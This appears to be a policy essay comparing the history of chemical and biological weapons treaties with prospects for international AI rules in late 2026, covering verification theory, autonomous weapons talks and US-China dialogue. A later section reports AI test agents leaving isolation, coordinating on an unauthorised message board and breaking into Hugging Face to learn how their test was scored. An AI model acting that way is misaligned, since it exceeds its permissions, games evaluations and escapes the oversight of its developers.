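| Gas | Use ban signed, 1899 | First mass use, 1915 | 1915 − 1899 = 16 years, ban first | Gas itself |
| | First mass use, 1915 | Use ban signed, 1925 | 1925 − 1915 = 10 years | First World War gases |
| | First mass use, 1915 | Possession ban signed, 1993 | 1993 − 1915 = 78 years | The same, then nerve agents and Novichoks |
| | First mass use, 1915 | Verified ban in force, 1997 | 1997 − 1915 = 82 years | The same |
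| | First mass use, 1915 | Declared stocks gone, 2023 | 2023 − 1915 = 108 years | The same |
| Biological | Use ban signed, 1925 | First mass use, 1940 | 1940 − 1925 = 15 years, ban first | Germ weapons themselves |
| | British draft, July 1969 | Possession ban signed, April 1972 | 2 years 9 months | None known |
| | British draft, July 1969 | Possession ban in force, March 1975 | 5 years 8 months | Genetic engineering begins |
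| | Possession ban signed, 1972 | First key defector, 1989 | 1989 − 1972 = 17 years | Genetically engineered agents |
| | Possession ban in force, 1975 | Verification | None by 2026, after 51 years | The same |

States had signed a ban on using each weapon about fifteen years before its first mass use, and neither ban prevented it. The BWC looks quick mainly because its lag is counted from a British draft. Counted from Japan's first large attacks in 1940, it took 35 years to enter into force, and it still has no inspectors. Only chemical weapons have a verified ban, which entered into force 82 years after their first mass use.

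Most of the delay came before governments had a text to sign. The CWC entered into force a little over four years after signature, and the BWC three years after.

Generations are harder to count than years because they have no agreed definition. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) counts 21 toxic agents in use by the end of the First World War, so armies had completed a round of development seven years before the Geneva Protocol. If a generation means a new family of agents, at least two more appeared before the CWC. Broad definitions covered the new agents in law, but inspectors' lists did not include Novichoks until 2019.

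### Which triggers fit

The next table compares four agreements and two failures on five possible triggers. "Recent mass harm" means large-scale use of the weapon within the previous ten years. "Low military value" means that the leading military powers of the time thought the weapon had little military value, even if they were wrong. "Feasible inspection" means that the main powers had a scheme they thought would work with an acceptable burden.

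| | Recent mass harm | Low military value | Great powers aligned | Feasible inspection | Industry support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | No | Yes | Mostly | None sought | No gas industry yet | Failed in 1915 |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No | No | Partly held |
| BWC, 1972 | No | Yes in Washington, no in Moscow | Yes | No | Little at stake | Ban without inspections |
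| Chemical talks, 1984–86 | Yes | No | No | Untested | Not yet | No treaty |
| CWC, 1993 | Yes | Falling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban with inspections |
| BWC protocol, 2001 | No | Yes, officially | No | Disputed | No | No agreement |

Disasters did not reliably lead to treaties. The BWC followed no recent disaster, Japan's attacks produced no treaty in the 1940s, and Iraq's use of gas did not end the deadlock in the chemical talks. But the Geneva Protocol is hard to imagine without the mass harm of the First World War, and mass harm probably also sped up the last stage of the CWC negotiations.

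Low military value is a better explanation, but it is also not enough on its own. Governments readily made the 1899 promise when gas seemed to have little military value, then abandoned it once gas looked useful. In 2001, no major power officially wanted biological weapons, yet governments still could not agree on how to check compliance.

The great powers were aligned on both possession bans, but powers that sign the same treaty are aligned on it almost by definition. Alignment counts as a cause only if it also appeared outside the talks, as it did in 1987, when Moscow was opening its missile sites too. There is weaker evidence of such alignment in 1971.

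The political scientist Jane Vaynman offers an explanation that avoids the circularity because it starts with events inside one of the rival states. In *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that a government won't sign a deal if it is sure its rival will cheat. Political upheaval in the rival state makes the government less sure, and a deal with strict monitoring then becomes worth the risk. This fits the CWC, which negotiators finished as the Soviet Union reformed and then collapsed, but not the BWC, which two adversaries joined without any monitoring.

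A combination of triggers fits the table better than any single one. Governments banned possession when the power leading the talks saw little value in the weapon, or less than before, and relations between the great powers were good enough for a deal. They added inspections only when negotiators had also found a tolerable way to inspect and industry had accepted it. Drawing on nuclear history, Maurer (2018) similarly argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that people have never agreed on what arms control is for, and that successful agreements have served several purposes at once: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. The CWC served at least two of these, since it destroyed the superpowers' own arsenals and bound poorer countries that might have wanted chemical weapons.

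### Why weak weapons are easier to ban

Scharre and Lamberth, who wrote their study for a Washington think tank, divide the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, danger to civilians and disruption of the political order. Feasibility depends on four things:

- whether the rule is clear
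- whether armies are able to obey it
- whether states can tell if others are obeying it
- how many states have to take part.

Military value matters most in deciding whether governments give up a weapon. The best evidence is that they gave up gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more useful. Gas still has some military value because it forces troops to wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot straight.

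The theory also gives a reason why armies used gas in the First World War and mostly held back in the Second. In 1915 nobody knew what gas could do, and Germany was desperate to break a stalemate. By 1939 governments had learned that gas would bring retaliation without deciding the war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by Lamberth and Scharre, supports the point about retaliation by citing James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Italy and Japan, for example, used gas against weaker enemies.

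The gas rule lasted longer than the limits on bombing partly because it was clearer. "No gas" is simple, while a rule that allowed bombing near the front but not in cities could be broken in many ways, including by accident. The paper recommends that a rule for a new weapon address its intended use instead of technical details that may change. The BWC and the CWC do this, but the Hague declaration was tied to projectiles.

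Horribleness is the weak part of the theory. The paper acknowledges that the process by which people come to see a weapon as inhumane is "not always logical", and that it cannot explain why poison seems worse than many other ways of dying. Without an independent measure of horribleness, it is easy to infer from a ban that the weapon must have seemed horrible. The paper's measure of success, restraint in what states do, is also generous. It rates the BWC "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one exception was a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. That rating fits the number of states that complied much better than the amount of weapons work that continued.

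### Why inspectors can see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, centre their explanation on checking, which Scharre and Lamberth treat as one condition among several. Arms races are expensive, and a state can prove that it is not arming by letting its rival inspect it, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom do this.

Their answer is that inspectors learn other things too. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they work it out in a model with two states. State B can try to arm in secret, at a cost *k*, and succeeds in a given period with probability *λ*. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, state A detects it with probability *τ*. With slightly simplified notation, A can make it worthwhile for B to keep a deal without inspections if

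*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is what the two states save by having a deal, which A can offer B as a reward for keeping it. *G* is what B gains from being armed rather than punished, and *δ* is the weight B gives to the future. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because the weapon succeeds and A then finds out, or because A detects the attempt first. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

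Inspections raise *τ*, so they make cheating less attractive. But they also improve A's prospects in a war, and if A learns enough, it will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. A therefore needs a minimum level of openness, and B can safely allow only a certain maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no deal is possible. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

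Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that include almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or air forces, because those limits would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections.

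The CWC followed much the same course, moving to managed access from inspections that no state could refuse. The treaty also uses one of the remedies Coe and Vaynman suggest, a third party that inspects and reports only on compliance. They add that this works only if states trust the third party, and the CIA reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy.

The BWC is an apparent counterexample to the theory, because states signed it without inspections and with very poor intelligence, so *τ* was close to zero. American officials also put *G* close to zero, but Soviet leaders put it much higher, so only the Soviet Union had much reason to cheat. In the model, a state signs because it expects the treaty to restrain its rival, but Washington did not sign for that reason. The theory therefore explains the Soviet violation better than it explains why the treaty was signed.

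It also goes too far on Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because their findings could help the United States overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. The agency that concealed his weapons also guarded him, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about his security. This is persuasive for the later 1990s, but until 1995 Iraq was hiding a biological programme, which was reason enough to obstruct inspectors.

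Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use the same trade-off to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. They ask how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look deeper when the uses are hard to tell apart, and deeper inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. A technology with both problems falls into a "dead zone" where agreements almost never succeed. Of the 24 technologies they studied, five spent at least part of their history there, including drones, cyber weapons and, since 1953, biotechnology. The only agreement in the zone is the BWC, which they consider badly flawed because nobody can verify it. They put chemical weapons in an easier group, because only specialised military units handle them and inspectors would learn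 little about the rest of the army.

This matches the outcomes, but the match may depend partly on how Vaynman and Volpe classified the two weapons. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised units, and both industries as spread throughout the economy, which makes the two weapons look alike. The objections to the BWC protocol in 2001 suggest a better distinction, which is that a chemical weapons plant has recognisable equipment and a biological one may not. Vaynman and Volpe also date biotechnology's entry into the dead zone to 1953, 16 years before Britain presented its draft. If that is right, governments lost their best chance of effective inspections through the delay. But the date probably makes the change too sudden, since the biotechnology industry took decades to grow.

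### A wider sample

Two kinds of weapon provide little evidence for any theory. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has compiled a database of arms control agreements dating back to 1817. The database first appeared in June 2024 and an extended version followed a year later, according to the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. Teams of researchers and students analysed it at a two-day event in April 2026.

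In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their strongest form of oversight. The highest category lets outsiders verify compliance, the next relies on states to report on themselves, and the third provides only for consultation. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, the largest group, have no oversight at all. The BWC is fairly ordinary by this standard, while the CWC is unusual.

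States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The CWC belonged to a short burst of verified agreements at the end of the Cold War, and the BWC protocol failed just after that burst. The physical difficulty of inspecting weapons can't have changed that abruptly, so the pattern supports a political explanation. Verification continued under existing agreements in the 2000s, when CWC inspectors were supervising the destruction of huge stockpiles.

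These figures should be treated with some caution. The article's heading refers to 40 per cent of "regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements, and a minor border arrangement counts as much as the CWC. The article also defines verification as the work of an independent body, but includes the American–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s, under which each side relied on its own satellites.

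Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 of the agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. The BWC scored 18.82, and START I, the American–Soviet nuclear treaty of 1991, scored 58.69. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions that the team attributes to politics. Agreements between two equally matched rivals did best, because each could demand the same access from the other. The team chose the weights, so small differences in the scores mean little. For example, the Antarctic Treaty scored slightly below the BWC, even though it lets parties inspect each other's stations and the BWC gives them no such right.

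Strict inspections do not seem to discourage states from joining. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) found no significant link between how demanding an agreement's verification is and how many states sign it without ratifying it. They suspect that domestic politics explains the failures to ratify, but they base this on other studies and individual cases, not on their database. Some of their membership figures also differ from current UN records. The history of gas weapons supports their view. The US Senate took fifty years to accept the Geneva Protocol, which had no inspections, and four to accept the CWC, which had many.

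### Few cases, movable dates and uncounted lives

The trigger table has only six rows, while its five yes-or-no triggers can combine in 32 ways, so almost any rule with two or three conditions could fit it. The rows are also not independent, because each treaty built on the ones before it. The Protocol took its wording from the failed Washington treaty, and the BWC obliged its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. The combination described above is therefore an untested hypothesis that fits the record. The case against single-cause explanations is stronger, because one clear counterexample shows that a trigger is not always necessary.

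Larger samples only partly help. The Uppsala database contains only agreements, so it can show what kind of oversight states accepted but not why other negotiations failed. Its size also depends on what counts as an agreement. Vaynman's count of about 225 since 1713 includes terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies. The study of 24 technologies also covers failed talks, but people still had to judge how to code each case.

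A critic could also object that starting the count at Ypres makes the lag look long. The CWC entered into force 61 years after the discovery of nerve agents, 25 years after the Soviet Union proposed a chemical treaty in 1972, and 13 years after the UN confirmed that gas was being used against Iran. The lag falls below ten years only if the count starts in August 1987, when Moscow had already accepted inspections on demand and the hardest dispute was over. That date is right for measuring how fast diplomats can work, but the catch-up claim is about preventing harm, so the count has to start no later than the harm did.

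The most serious objection to a table of lags is that it leaves out the people these rules protected, because nobody can count soldiers who were never gassed. If the Geneva Protocol helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, then the 78 years before a possession ban were much less dangerous than a reader of the table would assume. The same may be true of the decades since 1975, if governments decided never to start a programme because of the BWC.

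This is a good argument for the weak form of the claim, that governance eventually reduces harm, but nobody knows how much of the reduction the rules caused. Scharre and Lamberth call the Protocol helpful but not decisive in the Second World War, and think the limited value of gas mattered more. Counts of the victims of Japan's biological attacks and of gas in the First World War are also incomplete. The number of lives saved is even less certain, and could be high enough to make the treaties look much more successful than their dates suggest. That still wouldn't support the strong form, because the people gassed between 1915 and 1918 were harmed before any effective rule existed.

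## How far the comparison holds for AI, and where AI rules stand in December 2026

Few of the conditions that made the biological and chemical bans possible hold for AI in 2026, though some parts of AI come closer than others.

The largest difference is that AI promises both military power and economic growth, whereas Nixon's advisers could find no clear military use for lethal germs, and no civilian industry depended on biological weapons. President Donald Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November 2026 his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve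 humans, Bessent says*).

Peaceful and military uses are also harder to tell apart in AI than in chemistry. A nerve agent has almost no peaceful use, and a plant that makes one has recognisable equipment. The same AI model can help a hospital write software and help an attacker break into the hospital, and the two uses look alike from outside.

Private companies, not armies, make the most capable AI systems. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design rules. The small number of leading developers should help regulators, who would have far fewer sites to watch than the thousands of American biological facilities that worried Donald Mahley in 2001. But while chemical companies bargained over what inspectors could see in their plants, AI companies also bargain over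 what armies may do with their products. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* recounts that in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in September an appeals court upheld the label, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

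The AI industry's view of international rules is mixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The American chemical industry went much further when it endorsed the CWC in 1987.

Inspectors could count some parts of AI but not others. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and those chips could play the role that listed chemicals play in the CWC. But a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy, and a better algorithm is an idea. Both resemble microbes more than nerve gas because they are easy to hide and reproduce.

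| | Germ weapons, 1969–72 | Chemical weapons, 1987–93 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low in Washington, high in Moscow | Falling | High |
| Civilian value | None for the weapons, high for the science | None for the weapons, high for the industry | High for the same systems that cause concern |
| Main developers | Governments | Governments, with supplies from industry | A few private companies |
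| What inspectors could count | Very little | Listed chemicals, special plants | Advanced chips and data centres, but not copied models |
| Industry | Little at stake | In favour | Divided |
| Rival powers | Relations improving | Relations improving fast | Talking, but competing over chips |

AI as a whole falls into the dead zone by Vaynman and Volpe's test, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is spreading through armies and economies. Large-scale computing may be an exception.

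### How outsiders might check computing

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, works out how states might verify a rule on training large models. The scheme relies on technical work by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, and would run roughly as follows:

1. Governments agree on a rule for large training runs. A developer might have to stop, for example, when a model reaches a set level of skill at cyberattacks on a standard test.
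2. Each state declares its data centres and the advanced chips in them, much as states already declare nuclear material.
3. A mechanism built into the chips records evidence of what they do. In Shavit's design, a chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and the developer has to show which training run produced that snapshot.
4. Inspectors visit the data centres to confirm that the declared chips are there and that nobody has tampered with the mechanism.
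5. Other checks look for chips that went missing after they left the factory, and for data centres that nobody declared.

This design is attractive because it might reveal very little else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals could always reach a deal if inspections showed only whether a state was arming. A chip that proved a training run was within the rules, without exposing the model or its data, would come close to that. By Baker's rough calculations, the direct cost of inspections would also be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. There is a precedent for disclosing locations too, since the United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

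The scheme has serious weak points. In 2023 the chip mechanism still needed research, and chips already in use would not have it. The scheme would also have to prevent developers from using ordinary consumer chips to get around the rule. Algorithms improve too, so developers can do more with the same chips each year, and Baker notes that any threshold would therefore need updating. If the threshold keeps falling, it will eventually cover computing that ordinary businesses use.

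Undeclared sites are a more familiar problem. Baker records that nuclear inspectors once concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite their visits. Governments greatly strengthened the inspection system only after that failure. Chips can also go missing on the way to the customer. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

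A limit on training would not affect models that already exist, including stolen copies. Inspectors would be in much the same position with those models as they are with the BWC.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main difficulties would be no worse than ones that nuclear arms control overcame. That standard is a little generous, because it counts a difficulty as manageable if any one nuclear agreement dealt with something as hard, whereas an AI treaty might face all of them at once. States accepted nuclear inspections because they feared nuclear war, but Baker acknowledges that AI security was a fairly low priority for them.

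Baker advises starting with a limited system that can grow, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems had weaker predecessors. But the BWC shows that a limited system may not grow. Its parties started voluntary declarations in 1986, and forty years later they still have nothing stronger.

### What the analogy gets right and wrong

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) argue for learning from older treaties. They studied five arrangements, including the CWC, the BWC and nuclear inspections, and concluded that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. They also found precedents for persuading states to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and an AI agency could similarly share safe applications. The IAEA also reserves 13 of the 35 seats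 on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. A similar rule might reassure the leading AI powers that smaller states would not outvote them.

These are sensible lessons about how to design an agreement, but they are less useful for predicting whether governments will want one, because governments wanted all five of these arrangements.

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that calls for an AI treaty are premature. He says AI is not a weapon, though it can improve existing weapons and may create new ones, and that for now states can best address this by amending the treaties they have. Missile export controls rely on specific limits on range and payload, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to set lasting limits. He adds that an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, like the one that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis.

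Lewis is right that AI is a different kind of thing from a nerve agent. The CWC bans chemical work for some purposes and lets the industry operate under inspection, without trying to limit chemistry itself. A ban on certain uses of AI would follow that model. But a limit on how capable AI systems may become would be more like a limit on chemistry itself, and the record contains no example of that.

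His account of biological weapons is less reliable. He says nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out Japan's attacks on Chinese towns. Anyone who argues that these weapons deter their own users has to explain why they did not deter Japan.

The analogy has another flaw, which Lewis does not discuss. Defining a weapon by its owner's intentions works for gas, because a shell does nothing until somebody fires it. An AI company may have only good intentions and still lose control of a system that acts by itself. The Red Lines organisers therefore suggest rules on how AI systems behave as well as on how people use them. For example, they suggest banning the development of systems that can copy themselves without human permission, or that people could not switch off immediately if they lost control of them. The chemical and biological weapons treaties contain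 no such rules.

How well the comparison holds therefore depends on whether governments are trying to control autonomous weapons, AI help with chemical or biological weapons, or the development of the most capable AI systems.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack targets without human intervention, are the closest match to gas. They are weapons of war, and a ban on their use could be as short as the Geneva Protocol. But armies expect them to be much more useful than gas ever was. A ban would also be harder to check after an attack. UN experts could find mustard gas in Iran, but a drone's wreckage might not show whether a person approved its last attack.

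Governments have discussed such weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus. In October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat who was to chair one of the conference's committees, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on the subject, and takes the vote as evidence of broad support for controls.

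The conference ended on 21 November, a day late, with a weaker result. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from major military powers. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said the laws of war already covered the weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC, which appealed against gas in 1918, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty.

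Both reactions are fair. Delegates have moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, and the chemical talks also spent years on a draft full of disputed wording before politics changed. But the objections come from the states with the most to lose from a ban, and the consensus rule lets any one of them block the final text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Those states could write their own treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. But it would not bind the leading military powers, which is a serious gap because states that own these weapons will fear falling behind.

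Two days before the Geneva decision, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the same interview, Reuters reports, he described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises are very different, because a general who orders an offensive and then lets drones choose every target would keep the second but probably break the first.

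The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention an agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the promise will work. In 2024 the two countries' leaders made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

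The 1899 gas declaration showed that a promise achieves little when it is loosely worded and requires no sacrifice at the time. Still, governments between the wars based later bans on the declaration, and the Shenzhen statement could be useful in the same way if someone writes it down.

### AI help with chemical and biological weapons

A new rule is least necessary for toxins and microbes designed with AI, because the old treaties already apply. The general purpose criterion covers any toxin or microbe intended for an attack, whether a person or a computer designed it. Lewis mentions that American researchers have used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. Doing the same work to create viruses for attacking people would break the BWC.

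The treaties bind governments, though, and the help would come from a company's product. In 2025 the leading companies' own assessments of the biological risk from their newest models ranged from medium at Anthropic to high at OpenAI. Some companies have policies setting out the safeguards a model needs before release. The OPCW began listing ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons in a March 2026 report. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests that such lists could form the basis of an international ban on deploying models that give this help.

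Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if AI gives a sect like Aum Shinrikyo expert advice on chemical or biological weapons, and AI companies gain even less. Their interests are better aligned on preventing this than on any other AI issue. Similarly, the superpowers wanted the CWC partly to keep chemical weapons from everyone else. The most promising precedent may be the Australia Group's export controls, which needed no treaty. A handful of AI developers and their governments could agree on common safeguards just as informally.

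AI is harder to control in one respect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies, whereas the Australia Group could at least stop the next shipment. Lewis also argues that designing an agent is only part of the work, and that AI does not remove the difficulty of using it. This is somewhat reassuring, but only if AI helps with design and not with the rest of the work.

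### The most capable systems

The development of new models is the easiest part of AI to inspect because it depends on chips and data centres. It is also what the two leading powers least want to limit, since a limit would hold back their economies as well as their armies. A deal would require each to give up an advantage it still hopes to win. The situation is much closer to the chemical weapons talks of 1984 than to the biological weapons talks of 1971.

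Even so, during Xi's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh. The American text is almost identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

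*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such steps could stop problems from escalating. That seems right, since a communication channel can prevent misunderstandings, though it does not limit what either side builds. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

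The two leaders also disagreed at the September summit, where Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open when they met again in November. Those disputes matter for verification, because a system that counts chips would need the cooperation of the countries that now disagree over who may buy them. Lewis suspects that China might use negotiations to slow the United States down, and Chinese officials have obvious reason to suspect that a treaty based on American chips might be used to slow China down.

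Lewis also wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and that the American administration preferred to talk about trade. The presidents of China and the United States have since discussed AI at two meetings in two months, so one of the obstacles he described now looks smaller.

### Has a serious incident acted as a trigger?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

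The general purpose criterion does not cover this kind of harm, because OpenAI did not intend to attack anyone. A limit on training would not have covered it either, because the harm happened while the company was testing its agents.

The break-in may have helped bring about the channel for AI incidents that the September summit produced, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive. The timing suggests a link. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, from prominent people in technology and politics, before the summit. But the two governments' published wording on the channel does not refer to Hugging Face, and Bessent had another reason to want one, namely his concern about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks.

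The attack has had a clearer effect inside the United States. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and on 16 November California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court case can set a standard for American companies, but it cannot bind Chinese ones.

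The best historical parallel is the death of thousands of sheep near Dugway Proving Ground in 1968. That accident also happened at home, during a test, and embarrassed the people in charge without causing mass casualties. It helped bring about Nixon's review the following year, after which the United States gave up only the weapons that officials thought useless. If the Hugging Face incident has a similar effect, governments will make decisions about AI sooner but will be no more willing to give up what they want from it.

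### The Red Lines deadline

The Red Lines campaign asked governments to have an international agreement operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of early December, no such agreement exists, and nothing under negotiation could become one by then. The Geneva experts will not start drafting until 2027, and they will deal only with weapons.

The campaign's plan was less ambitious than its demand. By the end of 2026, it hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments opening them. A treaty would have come later, followed by ratification. The demand would therefore not have been met by the deadline even if the plan had fully succeeded, although a campaign may reasonably ask for more than it expects to get.

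The organisers can point to some existing rules. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it does not cover national defence. At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, leading companies voluntarily promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, but they chose the thresholds themselves. Over six months, the campaign held six workshops in five countries, and the same six dangers came up at each, including weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and loss of control. People who attend workshops on red lines are probably readier to agree than their governments are. Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW during the first removal of Syria's chemical weapons, signed the call.

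## Setting the lags against AI timelines

If governments took as long over AI as they took over chemical and biological weapons, the year an international AI agreement could be in force would depend on when the lag began. It could be counted from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to modern AI, or from July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. Adding three of the historical lags to each date gives six possible years.

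| Lag | From November 2022 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (biological weapons, from a draft treaty to a ban in force) | 2028 | 2032 |
| 13 years (gas, from first mass use to a use ban in force) | 2035 | 2039 |
| 82 years (gas, from first mass use to a verified ban in force) | 2104 | 2108 |

Whether any of these years is soon enough depends on how fast AI develops, and forecasters disagree about that by some twenty years.

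### A long forecast and a short one

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the longer forecast. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In April and May 2026 the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI on public sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional in the top tenth of the field on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

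Both years assume that it happens before 2100, which the median panelist in each group thought 80 per cent likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. These results are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts much faster progress. As of 10 November, it gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. It also predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which would be good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

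Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI itself. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. They then extended recent trends in several ways, and most of the resulting dates for the superhuman researcher fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

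There are reasons to doubt both forecasts. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their dates also move a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

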